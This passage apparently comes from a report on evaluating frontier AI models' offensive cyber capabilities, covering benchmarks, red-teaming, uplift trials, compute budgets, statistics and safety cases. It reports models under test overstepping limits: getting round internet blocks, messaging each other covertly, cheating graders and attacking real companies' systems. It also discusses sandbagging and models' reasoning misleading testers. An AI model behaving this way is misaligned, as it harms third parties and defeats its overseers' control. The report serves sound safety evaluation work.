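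The difficulty bands don't reliably track how hard the challenges are for models. Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones. Sol also did slightly better on hard challenges than on medium ones, 17 percent against 15. Either the predictions are off or the models have strengths that human experts didn't foresee. A model's score in one band is therefore weak evidence on its own, and Irregular recommends looking at the whole suite. Neither model has solved an elite challenge, but Sol's July test included only nine, so this offers little reassurance.

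Irregular also runs CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can carry an operation through many stages and recover when something goes wrong. In February, GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the scenarios. By July, Sol had solved 7 of 11 at least once, but its average success rate was only 28 percent. Astra solved 9 of 10 at least once and averaged 59 percent, compared with 27 percent for Sol in the same round of testing. The number of scenarios solved at least once matters most if an attacker can retry without being noticed, while the average is much more important if the attacker gets only one chance before the defenders react.

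### What a zero-day proves

Unlike a high benchmark score, a working exploit for a previously unreported flaw can't result from contamination or an artificially easy problem. The flaw had also survived any checks by the product's makers and outside researchers.

Sol found several vulnerabilities in tests by Irregular. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes one in a widely used database server that let someone with a restricted, read-only account take over the database. Irregular estimated that an experienced specialist would need several days to find and exploit it. Another vulnerability let a malicious phone app read, change or delete files belonging to other apps, on devices with the latest security updates.

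A single discovery is poor evidence of how often a model will succeed, though. Its significance depends heavily on whether the model examined 5 products or 5,000, and on how much the search cost. The flaw may also be useless to an attacker because the faulty code doesn't run in normal installations or outsiders can't reach it. In one case, Astra exploited a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine and ran its own code, but Irregular had disabled the browser's content sandbox, a further layer of protection. Under ordinary settings, an attacker would need a second flaw to escape the sandbox.

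Finding a zero-day does not necessarily show that a new model is more dangerous than the last one. GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe of the flaws that Sol found, and Irregular concluded that the previous generation already had this capability.

Sol's most instructive success was nearly a zero-day, but the developers had already written a fix. Irregular asked Sol to escape from software that isolates running code. Sol found the fix in the project's public records, where the developers had added it 55 minutes before the test began. It guessed that the fix concerned security, worked out the flaw and had a working exploit about five hours after the fix appeared. The developers released the fixed version four days later. A test limited to unknown flaws would have excluded this exploit, even though anyone running the software during those four days would have been exposed.

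### Whether Astra has defeated a hardened target

AISI's and Irregular's conclusions about GPT-6 Astra seem to conflict. AISI says Zero Energy supports OpenAI's Critical rating, and in particular that the Astra models can devise and carry out a new, complete attack on a hardened target when given a high-level goal. Irregular says the abilities it observed did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets".

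AISI and Irregular are probably using "hardened" in different ways. AISI's network follows many recommended practices but is small and has no security team. Irregular has models attack individual products, the most difficult of which have had years of investment in security. A model could break into a network like AISI's but fail against those products, since even a careful company's network may have one badly configured machine that lets an attacker in.

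Zero Energy is strong evidence that Astra can work without help and find a route that nobody prepared for it. It is weaker evidence that Astra can carry out a complete attack, because the misconfiguration had already given the models some of the access that an outsider would have to gain. OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level in September, well before AISI published these results, so the results are a later check on that decision rather than its basis.

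### Expert red-teaming

In expert red-teaming, security specialists use the model as a capable attacker might, following promising leads rather than a fixed list of tasks. When OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, it cited "expert assessments" as well as test results, according to SiliconANGLE.

Unlike a scoring program, a specialist can often tell whether a model failed because it lacked an idea or merely a tool, and whether a person could finish the job in an afternoon. Specialists can also recognise an unusual approach. In one FrontierCyber challenge, where the only way into a phone was a text message, a model tried to use the message to activate the phone's voice assistant. An expert reading the log would see that the model was looking for weaknesses in how the phone's services interact, but a pass-or-fail score wouldn't record this.

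Red-teaming also provides some of the little evidence about skilled attackers who use AI models. An expert who steers the model, corrects its mistakes and drops its bad ideas can achieve more than the model would alone, and a state hacking unit would work similarly. OpenAI's VulnLMP included some of this guidance, since people supervised and redirected Sol's searches of real software.

Nobody can run the same exercise twice. According to Irregular, the results of unstructured searches for flaws depend on the choice of system, the timing, the tools, the operator's set-up and luck. The specialist's skill also affects the results. Suppose a specialist finds two flaws in a product during two weeks with an old model, then five during two weeks with a new one. The new model may be better, or the specialist may have learned the product during the first two weeks. Using a second specialist for the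 new model would remove the learning effect but add the difference between the two people.

Developers can reduce the problem by randomly assigning several experts to each model, giving them equal time and keeping full logs. They can also turn the experts' findings into fixed tests. For example, if an expert discovers that a model is good at spotting unannounced security fixes, the developer can collect fifty such fixes and measure how often each later model exploits the flaw that was fixed. The experts can then look for abilities that nobody has thought to test.

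### Trials with people

Several companies' thresholds concern how much a model helps a person, which a randomised trial can measure directly. The developer recruits people who resemble the attackers in its threat model, such as computing students with no security training, and assigns them to groups at random. Every group gets the same targets, the same amount of time and ordinary internet access. One group also gets the new model, with its safeguards off. Random assignment means the groups are likely to be similar in skill, so a large difference in results is probably due to the model. To measure the marginal uplift, the developer can give the comparison group the best model already available.

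Meta ran an early study of this kind in 2024, before releasing its Llama 3.1 models. The 62 volunteers were Meta employees, half of whom had experience in offensive security. Each first attempted a hacking challenge using only the internet, then a different challenge of similar difficulty using the internet and the largest Llama model. Meta found no statistically significant uplift for either group.

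All the volunteers used the model second, so practice, tiredness or any difference between the two challenges could have exaggerated or hidden its effect. A proper control group would have avoided this problem. The result is also of little use now, because Llama answered questions in a chat window while the volunteers did the hacking, and current models can carry out the commands themselves.

A trial may need hundreds of people to detect a doubling in beginners' success rate. If 10 percent succeed without the model and 20 percent succeed with it, a developer needs about 200 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance. Meta had 31 in each of its two groups. A trial of that size can detect a dramatic effect but can easily miss a smaller one that would matter a great deal across thousands of attackers.

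### Why most decisions rest on autonomous tests

Developers seldom have evidence comparing people working with and without a model when they judge its cyber capability. The cyber part of OpenAI's July report covers six of the company's own evaluations and the work of two outside testers, and none of them makes this comparison. AISI's and Irregular's tests of Astra also had the model work alone.

Cost is one reason. Twelve runs of Zero Energy cost roughly $2,000 in model use at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price. If 400 people each spent eight hours on a trial at $50 an hour, their time alone would cost $160,000. The developer would also have to give a powerful hacking assistant to hundreds of people and make sure they used it only on the practice targets. By the time it had recruited them and analysed the results, the model might have changed. Mythos Preview's completion rate on The Last Ones doubled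 between two AISI reports about a month apart.

Autonomous tests directly address thresholds that describe what a model can do by itself, as OpenAI's mostly do. These tests are only a substitute measure for thresholds that describe the help a model gives a person.

They are a good substitute when the model succeeds, because a beginner can then leave the attack to the model. In the tests, AISI's professionals set up the harness and gave the model access to the target. A beginner would still have to do both, so the score somewhat overstates what an untrained person would achieve. But a trial would probably still show that such a model gives beginners substantial help.

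Substituting an autonomous test for a trial with people is much less safe when the model fails the test. Sol never solved Zero Energy alone, but it might have done so with a moderately skilled person stepping in whenever it got stuck, even if that person couldn't have solved it without the model. Trials with people would therefore be most useful for models that just fall short in autonomous tests. Developers are unlikely to pay for a trial at that point, because they already have a result that allows them to release the model.

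## Setting the test conditions and reading the numbers

A model's failure in a test supports releasing it only if the model couldn't have done much better under other conditions. If a test misses an ability the model has, the result is a false negative, and a developer who relies on it may release the model without the safeguards it needs. Testers try to prevent this through elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance. They also have to record the conditions of each test, because readers can learn very little from a score of 20 percent without knowing what resources the model had.

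### The conditions behind a score

The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing the model version the developer will release, or one very close to it. Some developers instead test an earlier training snapshot, then use automated measurements to check that later changes have stayed within limits. These techniques aren't reliable yet, so developers who use them allow for some further gain in the model's ability.

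Testers then have to decide what to do about the model's two layers of safeguards. The model itself is trained to refuse harmful requests, and separate programs called classifiers monitor its work and block dangerous parts of it. OpenAI (2026) said in July that it runs its exploitation tests without classifiers, and with models that refuse less, to estimate their maximum ability. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the models also had no classifiers but kept their safety training.

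The Forum advises developers to keep a low-refusal version of the model for testing only, sometimes with extra training in the dangerous skill. Refusals hide an ability without removing it, and even attackers with few resources can often get past them, either with a jailbreak (a prompt meant to bypass a model's safety training) or by training the model a little further. Extra training can damage a model's other skills, so it is safer to test both versions and keep the higher score. SecureBio, a non-profit that tested Sol's biology skills for OpenAI, ran both and reported the strongest configuration.

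Published scores can come from a version of a model that most people can't use. OpenAI's September results for Astra reflect the access defenders get through a programme called Daybreak Blue, and the default version would probably do worse.

Testers make just as many choices about tools, harness and limits. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) used OpenAI's coding tool as the harness for GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.7. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1 had no harness of their own, so they also ran in Anthropic's. Every model got the same attack tools, with short instructions for using them. Each model had 150 steps for an attack on a website, 500 for one that continued inside the network, a two-hour limit and three attempts.

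Any of these limits could cause a model to fail. A model that needs 520 steps for a network task gets the same score as one that could never do it, and DeepSeek's model may have lost points because it ran in a harness built for Claude. Using one harness for every model makes the comparison fairer. But an attacker would use whichever harness works best, so a developer judging a threshold should test the model in that harness.

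### Matching the effort to the attacker

No team can try every way of getting better performance out of a model, so the Forum recommends aiming for what the attackers in the threat model could realistically achieve, given their money, skills and alternatives.

A small extortion gang would probably use an ordinary account, published jailbreaks and freely available agent software. Testers can imitate it with the same tools and a modest budget. A state agency that had stolen the model's weights could remove its refusals, train it on exploits, build a custom harness and spend far more on each target. A model that fails under the gang's conditions may still succeed under the agency's, so testers can't use the first result to rule out the second threat. If the model fails even with the agency's resources, it is unlikely to succeed for the gang.

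Testers can use results from past models to decide how much work on prompts and tools is enough. If better prompts and tools raised the last three models' scores by a few points, they will probably do about the same for a slightly improved successor. The Forum recommends new experiments after a large jump in ability, because past gains may no longer predict new ones.

Developers also need a margin for techniques that don't exist yet, because outsiders often find better ways to use a model soon after its release. Suppose experts associate a score of 50 with dangerous ability, and a new model scores 38. The measurement could be wrong by 5 points, and better harnesses added 8 points to the previous model's score in the six months after its release. The new model could therefore reach 51 within six months without further training. The developer can't rule out that the model will reach the threshold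 in that time, though it might be able to rule this out for a shorter period and then test again.

### How scores rise with the computing budget

For a long time, testers could cap a model's computing budget with little effect on the results, because models soon got stuck and used the rest of the budget without making progress. That began to change with the models of November 2025. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports joint work with Irregular in which recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the limit was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

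AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent with 50 million, which could be enough to change a threshold decision. AISI warns that its samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to measure the success rates precisely.

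A later study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured whether scores were still rising when the budget ran out. If B is the largest budget and y the score in percent, the slope at the end is:

g = [y(B) − y(B/2)] / log₁₀ 2

A model that scores 60 percent with 25 million tokens and 63 percent with 50 million has a slope of about 10 points per tenfold increase in budget (3 / log₁₀ 2). The researchers counted a curve as nearly flat if its slope was below 1. On AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models still had slopes above 1 at 50 million tokens, so their scores are lower bounds on what they could do.

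Simulated networks gave a similar result. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found no plateau. When AISI tested Mythos Preview in April, its performance was still improving at the 100-million-token limit. The newer version of Mythos Preview did level off on The Last Ones, because it had little left to gain. The much weaker Sonnet 4.5 also leveled off, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability. A flat curve is evidence of inability only at a low score, and even then better tools might raise the score.

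A token limit hurts performance most on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the tokens a model needs with the time a skilled person would take. A task that takes a person a minute uses thousands of tokens, an hour's work uses millions, and a week's work uses billions. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those tasks most resemble a complete attack. No model finished The Last Ones, which would take a person about 20 hours, with a limit below 30 million tokens.

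AISI also estimates a model's time horizon, defined here as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which the model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon from about 2 hours to 14. Over the past year, the horizon grew about 60 percent faster when AISI measured it with the larger budget. A developer that tests with small budgets may therefore misjudge both how capable its model is and how soon the next one will reach a threshold.

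These budgets aren't expensive for an attacker. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Five runs of each of 71 tasks would cost around $3,500 at that average.

Irregular suggests calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at each of three budgets. With $2 per attempt it succeeds once, at a cost of $40 per success. With $10 it succeeds 8 times, at $25 each, and with $40 it succeeds 9 times, at about $89 each. The middle budget has the lowest cost per success and may be a good guide to what criminals would pay. But testing only up to that budget is not enough to rule out that the model has crossed a threshold, because a state agency would willingly pay $89 for a working exploit.

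Shi and colleagues varied the time limit from 30 to 90 minutes and the spending limit from $1 to $10 per task, and found diminishing returns from both. This is compatible with AISI's findings. If every doubling of the token budget adds the same number of points, the second million tokens adds as much as the next two million together, so each extra token adds less than the last. The score can still rise a long way if the budget keeps doubling.

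A model given a large budget may not use it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two long research projects in which the agents spent less than half their budget for model use. One agent stopped seven hours before the deadline, although its own reviewer had just rejected the work. A cyber test can fail in the same way, although these projects weren't hacking tasks. Testers need to report both the tokens a model was allowed and the tokens it spent, and to prompt it to continue when it stops early.

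### One attempt or many

An attacker can also spend a budget on repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has about a 40 percent chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 92 percent chance in fifty. A success rate that looks negligible in a table of results can therefore be enough for an attacker who is willing to keep trying.

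The formula works only if the attempts are independent, and often they aren't. Shi and colleagues found that when a model failed a task, it nearly always failed again on later attempts, because it tended to repeat its mistakes. Telling the model what had gone wrong helped much more than simply letting it retry.

An average score also doesn't show how successes are distributed across tasks. Suppose one model has a 5 percent chance of solving each of 100 tasks, while another always solves five of them and never solves the rest. Both average 5 percent, but after fifty attempts per task, the first will have solved about 92 tasks and the second only five. Testers therefore have to apply the formula to each task separately, which requires repeated runs of each.

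*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* separates the two cases by measuring reach, the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two of five runs, and reliability, how often it solves the tasks within its reach. Requiring two successes excludes lucky ones, which makes sense for tracking progress but is too strict for ruling out a capability. A task that a model solves 5 percent of the time has only about a 2 percent chance of counting as within reach, yet an attacker who could run the model fifty times would probably solve it.

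The single-attempt rate is the right measure when a failed attempt has consequences for the attacker. On a monitored network, for example, defenders can detect someone who makes many attempts. This is partly why OpenAI scores CVE-Bench, its consistency test, by the average single-attempt success rate over three runs of each task.

The best of many attempts matters more when failures are private and success is easy to recognise. Someone developing an exploit can install the target software on their own computer, let the model fail a thousand times and keep the one version that works. To rule out such an ability, an AI developer should look at the best result from many attempts with a large budget. A real attack may allow unlimited practice on the exploit but only one chance to use it, so one number won't describe it.

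### What ten attempts can establish

Long tests are expensive, and testers often make only ten attempts. If all ten fail, the success rate could still be fairly high. The usual 95 percent upper bound u is the rate at which n failures in a row would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05, so u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After ten failures, u is about 26 percent. At that rate, an attacker who made ten attempts would succeed at least once about 95 percent of the time, so ten failures can't rule out a model that would nearly always work for someone willing to retry. The August version of Sol failed sixteen times on the firewall scenario, which is consistent with a success rate of up to 17 percent. The bound falls to 6 percent after fifty failures and to 1 percent after about 300.

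Comparisons between models are just as uncertain. On The Last Ones, Sol finished 7 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 finished 2 of 10, according to OpenAI's July report. If the two models were equally good, chance alone would divide the nine successes at least this unevenly about 7 percent of the time (two-sided p = 0.07 by Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples). That is slightly above the conventional 5 percent cutoff for statistical significance. AISI's earlier figure for GPT-5.5 was 3 of 10, and that one additional success raises p to 0.18.

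The data and other tests favour Sol, so it would be a mistake to conclude that it is no better than GPT-5.5. The 5 percent convention protects researchers from announcing effects that don't exist, but for a developer, missing a real ability is the worse error. A developer that waits for statistical significance before taking precautions is assuming that the model lacks the ability until there is strong evidence otherwise.

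Repeating runs doesn't remove every source of error, because the tasks are themselves a sample. If a model always solves 25 of 50 tasks and never solves the others, it scores exactly 50 percent however often the testers repeat the test. But if the 50 tasks represent a much larger class of similar problems, the score has a margin of error of about 14 points in either direction, which testers can shrink only by adding more tasks.

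AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a tool that allocates test runs by continuing where the results are uncertain and stopping where the estimate is precise or stable enough. Testers should choose the stopping rule before they see any results, because stopping as soon as the score looks reassuring biases the results toward reassuring scores.

### Why a model failed

Testers have to read the logs to explain the failures, because even a precise failure rate doesn't show their cause. Where the cause is still unclear, they have to change one condition and run the test again.

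| Possible cause | What the logs tend to contain | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of ability | Varied, serious attempts that stall at the same step | Give the model more budget and better tools; little changes |
| Refusal | The model declines or gives only vague help | Repeat the test with a low-refusal version |
| Broken set-up | Tool errors, a target that doesn't respond, very uneven results on similar tasks | Run a known solution, or an older model with a known score |
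| Limit reached | The run ends while the model is making progress | Raise the limit |
| Early stopping | The model gives up with most of its budget left | Prompt it to continue |
| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | A score well below what related tests predict, with no other explanation | Make the task look less like a test, or train the model briefly on similar tasks |

If testers have no low-refusal version of the model, they can calculate the score twice, once counting refusals as failures and once as successes. OpenAI does this with some of its biology questions, where the indicative threshold is 80 percent. GPT-5.4 scored 65 percent with refusals counted as failures and 83.8 percent with them counted as successes, so whether it passed the threshold depended on how refusals were counted. The higher figure overstates the model's ability, because it would have answered some of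 the refused questions wrongly. But if even that figure is below the threshold, refusals can't explain the low score.

The Forum divides the remaining problems by how easily an attacker could fix them. A bad prompt or a missing tool is easy to fix, so testers should correct it and rerun the test. Other limitations may stop some attackers in some situations, and a few are barriers for everyone. Only the last kind can support a lasting rule-out.

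Sandbagging is the hardest cause of a low score to rule out. A surprisingly low score is weak evidence of it, because AISI has found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the task set. A better sign is a sudden improvement after too little training to have taught the model the skill.

A model's written reasoning may reveal that it intends to do badly on a test, but testers can't take that reasoning at face value. Anthropic studied a run in which Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, although it had clear evidence that they were real and acted consistently with knowing this. Anthropic at first accepted the model's explanation but later regretted it. If a model's reasoning can mislead testers about whether it believes its surroundings are real, it can also mislead them about whether the model is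 doing its best, and no set of checks yet proves that a model is doing so.

### When models under test reached real systems

Good elicitation means removing safeguards, allowing long runs and setting very hard tasks. In 2026 these choices contributed to several incidents in which models reached real systems outside the test environment.

| Test | Internet access | What contributed | What the models reached |
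|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Blocked, but the models got around the block | Many tasks that no model had solved; no monitoring of the models' reasoning | OpenAI's research systems, Hugging Face, accounts on other services |
| Claude models in Irregular's tests, from January | Left open by mistake | Prompts that denied there was internet access and set no limits on the search | Systems of several organisations |
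| Gemini in Irregular's tests, May | Left open by mistake | An invented company whose name matched a real internet domain | Systems of three companies |
| AISI, July | On deliberately | No monitor built for the test; faulty prompts | Real people and an open-source project, without success in the worst attempts |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the fullest account of the incident's causes. The main model was an internal research model about as large as Sol. It was working on ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and 93 percent of the tasks they discussed were among those 198. They searched outside systems for the answers rather than giving up.

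OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of many models in training and most of its internal coding agents, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. Staff had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related problem in early July did not know how significant this was.

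The incident also made the test's results less reliable. Once agents share discoveries, their runs are no longer independent attempts by one model. OpenAI's grader checked only the flag and left out the published benchmark's second check. Most of the agents had already obtained the flag by cheating.

The models in Irregular's tests didn't need to escape from anything. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Gemini mistook real companies for authorised targets, and that Google doesn't consider this misalignment. Anthropic at first explained its own incidents in much the same way, but changed its mind after re-running parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more readily but mostly continued the attack, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes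 the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness. Google's explanation may still be right for Gemini.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models, in which AISI found 19 unauthorised actions. Such actions occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with Sol. These rates are less informative than they look, because most of the actions belonged to one connected line of activity and later agents reused what an earlier one had left behind. AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and didn't reconsider soon enough as models improved. Some prompts also misled the model into believing that no permitted solution existed, though it sometimes broke the rules even with correct instructions.

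### Containment and its effect on the score

The incidents have changed how testers set up cyber evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now asks outside testers to keep the internet off by default, verify the isolation before every evaluation and have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox under close supervision. Testers also have to confirm that each task can be solved, because agents are more likely to go outside the limits of the test when it can't.

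Prompts must give instructions specifying which targets and actions the test allows. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has left a connection open, whereas "You do not have internet access" would then be false and give the model a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. A live monitor must end any run that goes outside the limits. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access, and OpenAI requires monitoring for all tests in which models at Sol's level or above use tools.

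Each of these measures can lower the score. A model without internet access lacks tools and manuals that an attacker would have, although testers can put copies of many of them inside the sandbox. A model restricted to a stated scope may ignore routes that an attacker would try. The production harness and system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) cut the model's tendency to attack OpenAI's infrastructure by a factor of more than 100, but they may also affect its hacking ability.

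Runs that a safety monitor ends early need separate treatment, because counting them as failures can make the model look weaker than it is. Suppose a monitor stops 8 of 40 runs, and the model succeeds in 12 of the other 32. The success rate is 30 percent if the stopped runs count as failures, and 50 percent if all eight would have succeeded. Reporting both figures avoids this problem and requires no extra runs.

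Testers can also use decoys to study dangerous behaviour. OpenAI built a test from ExploitGym's hardest tasks in which a model could try to attack simulated versions of the surrounding security systems. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. In Anthropic's version, Mythos 5 took seriously harmful actions about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time.

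These figures measure what a model will do rather than how well it can hack. They are also hard to apply to real systems. Anthropic's newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. Astra may have left the decoys alone because it stays within limits or because it recognised them as decoys, so its testers still need a sandbox that would hold if it tried to escape.

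## Reasoning from test results to a threshold judgement

After testing, the developer uses the scores, logs and doubtful runs to conclude that the model has reached the threshold, that it hasn't, or that the evidence doesn't rule it out. These conclusions need very different amounts of evidence.

### What a developer has to show

To conclude that a model has reached a threshold, a developer needs positive evidence for every condition in it. When a condition asks only whether the model can do something, one clean demonstration may be enough. For example, a model that has taken over a well-defended network unaided and without cheating has shown that it can, even if its next ten attempts fail. Conditions with words like "many" or "reliably" need repeated successes.

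A rule-out is harder, because it is a claim about everything the attackers in the threat model could get the model to do, including by methods the testers never tried. Failed tests, however many, support a rule-out only if the attack requires the skill tested and the model would still have failed with all the tools, money and attempts available to those attackers.

Developers conclude that a capability "cannot be ruled out" when they can show neither that a model has reached the threshold nor that it falls short. This conclusion covers different situations. One model may have met every condition but one, while testers may have received another too late to test it properly. A developer that reaches this conclusion should name the missing evidence so that others know what would change it.

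In effect, the burden of proof is on whoever wants to release the model without extra safeguards. A company could reverse this and treat every model as harmless until testers proved otherwise. Whether that would be reasonable depends on how bad it would be to release a dangerous model without extra safeguards, compared with adding them to a harmless one.

### The cost of each mistake

Wrongly restricting a model and wrongly clearing it both do harm, but only the restriction is easy to reverse. The developer can lift it once better tests are available, while nobody can undo the attacks that follow a wrong clearance.

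Let p be the probability that the model has reached the threshold. Let M be the net harm of going without precautions if it has, and F the cost of unnecessary precautions if it hasn't. Precautions are then the better choice on average when:

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M)

If M is 19 times as large as F, the cut-off is 5 percent, and the developer has to be at least 95 percent sure before it clears the model. If M is only three times as large, 75 percent is enough.

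F can be large, since precautions can halt a company's research or hinder defenders. M is smaller if criminals can get an equally capable model elsewhere. The cut-off therefore depends on which precaution the company is considering. F is small for monitoring suspicious accounts, so a low p justifies it, while stopping a training run needs a much higher p. Nobody has good figures for M or F, so the formula can't settle a real case. But two people can use it to find out whether they disagree about the model or about how bad each mistake would be.

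### Indicative scores

Developers often decide in advance what score on each test would suggest dangerous ability. One of the methods the Frontier Model Forum describes is to base that score on the performance of human experts. A developer can then argue that if a beginner using the model does far worse than an expert, lack of expertise is still a bottleneck. This assumes that the risk becomes unacceptable only near expert level. The Forum's example is biology, and the assumption is weaker for hacking, because attackers can repeat a mediocre attack against thousands of targets.

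A developer can also use results from a realistic test to set a threshold on a simpler one. Suppose five earlier models attempted both a set of puzzles and a long attack on a simulated network. The three that scored below 60 on the puzzles never completed the attack, and the two that scored above 75 did. The score that indicates dangerous capability is probably between 60 and 75. A careful team would set the threshold at 60, because it has no results from models in that range, and might lower it to 52 to allow for better harnesses after release. Without such evidence, the developer has to rely on experts' estimates and add a safety margin.

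Passing a set of tests may be necessary but not sufficient for concluding that a model has reached a threshold, as with OpenAI's three tests for its High level. A model that clearly lacks a skill an attack requires can't carry out that attack alone, but one that passes every test may still be unable to combine the skills, or may lack one that nobody thought to test. A low score can therefore help rule out that a model has reached the threshold, while a high score mostly shows that more investigation or some precaution is needed.

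A low score is weaker evidence that a model is below a threshold if an attacker can supply the missing skill another way, such as by hiring someone. The University of California, Berkeley white paper *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single benchmark can determine whether a model has crossed such a threshold. The developer has to combine several kinds of evidence.

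### An invented set of results

Suppose a company's threshold is "significant help to criminals who attack ordinary companies", and its new model is called Heron. The testers gave Heron tasks at five levels of difficulty, with ten tasks per level and five attempts at each task. It succeeded at these rates:

| Skill | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
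| Exploiting a known flaw | 94% | 76% | 40% | 16% | 4% | 46% |
| Moving through a network after the break-in | 60% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16% |

Beginners with internet access averaged 15 percent on exploitation and 5 percent on movement. Apprentices with a year of security training averaged 50 and 30 percent. Heron completed a full attack on a simulated company network in 2 of 20 attempts.

### Overall expert judgement

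The simplest way to combine these results is to ask experienced people for an overall judgement. The company gives the scores and logs to five security specialists. They notice that in both successful attacks Heron found an administrator's password in an unprotected file, and that 13 of the 18 failed attempts stalled at the second machine. Two specialists regard the successes as luck and place Heron below the threshold. The other three reply that plenty of real companies leave passwords unprotected. The panel votes three to two that it cannot rule out that Heron has reached the threshold.

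The specialists used details that the scores leave out, which is the main advantage of this method, but five other specialists might have voted the other way, which is its weakness.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of how uneven expert estimates can be. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI of various abilities would change a ransomware attack. An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's should usually give a wider range, to reflect the disagreement. The correlation between an expert's distance from the group and the width of their range ran from 0.8 for one expert to 0.08 for another, who was about as confident when far from the group as when close to it. One expert gave an estimate three times lower than the figure for attackers without AI, apparently having overlooked that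 figure. Another gave the same estimate even when the AI could do harder tasks.

To limit such problems, the experts made their estimates separately, discussed their reasons in a workshop, and then estimated again on their own. Heron's panel could do the same. This would reduce the influence of whoever argues most forcefully, but it would not help with things that none of the five knows.

### The safety case template

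A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The nuclear and rail industries have long used them. In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), Goemans, Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) provide a template for arguing that a model is too weak to add unacceptable cyber risk. The template divides that claim into narrower ones until test results can support each directly.

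Applied to Heron, the argument runs as follows:

1. Heron poses no unacceptable cyber risk if this is true of both familiar and entirely new kinds of attack. Nobody can test for the new kinds in advance, so the company promises to monitor for them, revise the safety case and withdraw the model if necessary.
2. For familiar attacks, the company lists risk models, the template's name for threat models. It tests at least the easiest, on the theory that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. Here, the question is whether Heron could raise a beginner to an apprentice's level in attacking an ordinary company.
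3. The exploitation and movement tasks are the proxy tasks, which stand in for the real attack. The apprentices' averages of 50 and 30 percent are the marks that Heron must stay below.
4. Heron scored 46 and 16 percent, and the testers have evidence that it could not have done much better.

The results support a rule-out if taken literally, but Goemans and colleagues also require the developer to list "defeaters", reasons a claim may be false despite the evidence for it. Heron's case has several. The gap between 46 and 50 could be sampling error. The two successful attacks on the simulated network suggest that the proxy tasks understate what Heron can do. The most serious defeater is that the claim is about a beginner using Heron, while the company tested Heron alone. The beginner might help it past the steps where it gets stuck, and the two together might outscore an apprentice.

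The argument therefore fails, but the company can see exactly where, and it knows it needs a trial in which beginners use Heron. An expert panel might have recommended the same trial, but only if a member had happened to notice the gap.

One weakness of the template is that it treats each claim as either established or not, which leaves out small doubts that add up across claims. If the argument depends on eight independent claims and each is 95 percent likely to be true, the chance that all eight are true is about 66 percent (0.95⁸). Goemans and colleagues suggest that later versions assign a probability to each claim. They kept the overall threshold in words because they thought that nobody could yet reliably evaluate a numerical risk threshold, and that linking test scores to such a threshold would suggest more rigour than exists.

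Testing the easiest risk models first is also a doubtful approach, because what is easy for people isn't always easy for a model. On Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark, Astra solved more of the hard challenges than of the medium ones. In 2024 the researchers could still call attacks by AI acting alone speculative, but a developer that uses the template today needs a separate branch for such attacks.

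### Reading a capability level from a curve

Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes a much simpler calculation. Testers plot the model's success rate against task difficulty. The curve normally starts near 100 percent and falls towards zero as tasks get harder. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve falls to a success rate the testers chose in advance, such as 10 percent.

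On exploitation, Heron's success rate falls from 16 percent at level 4 to 4 percent at level 5. With a straight line between the two points, it reaches 10 percent at:

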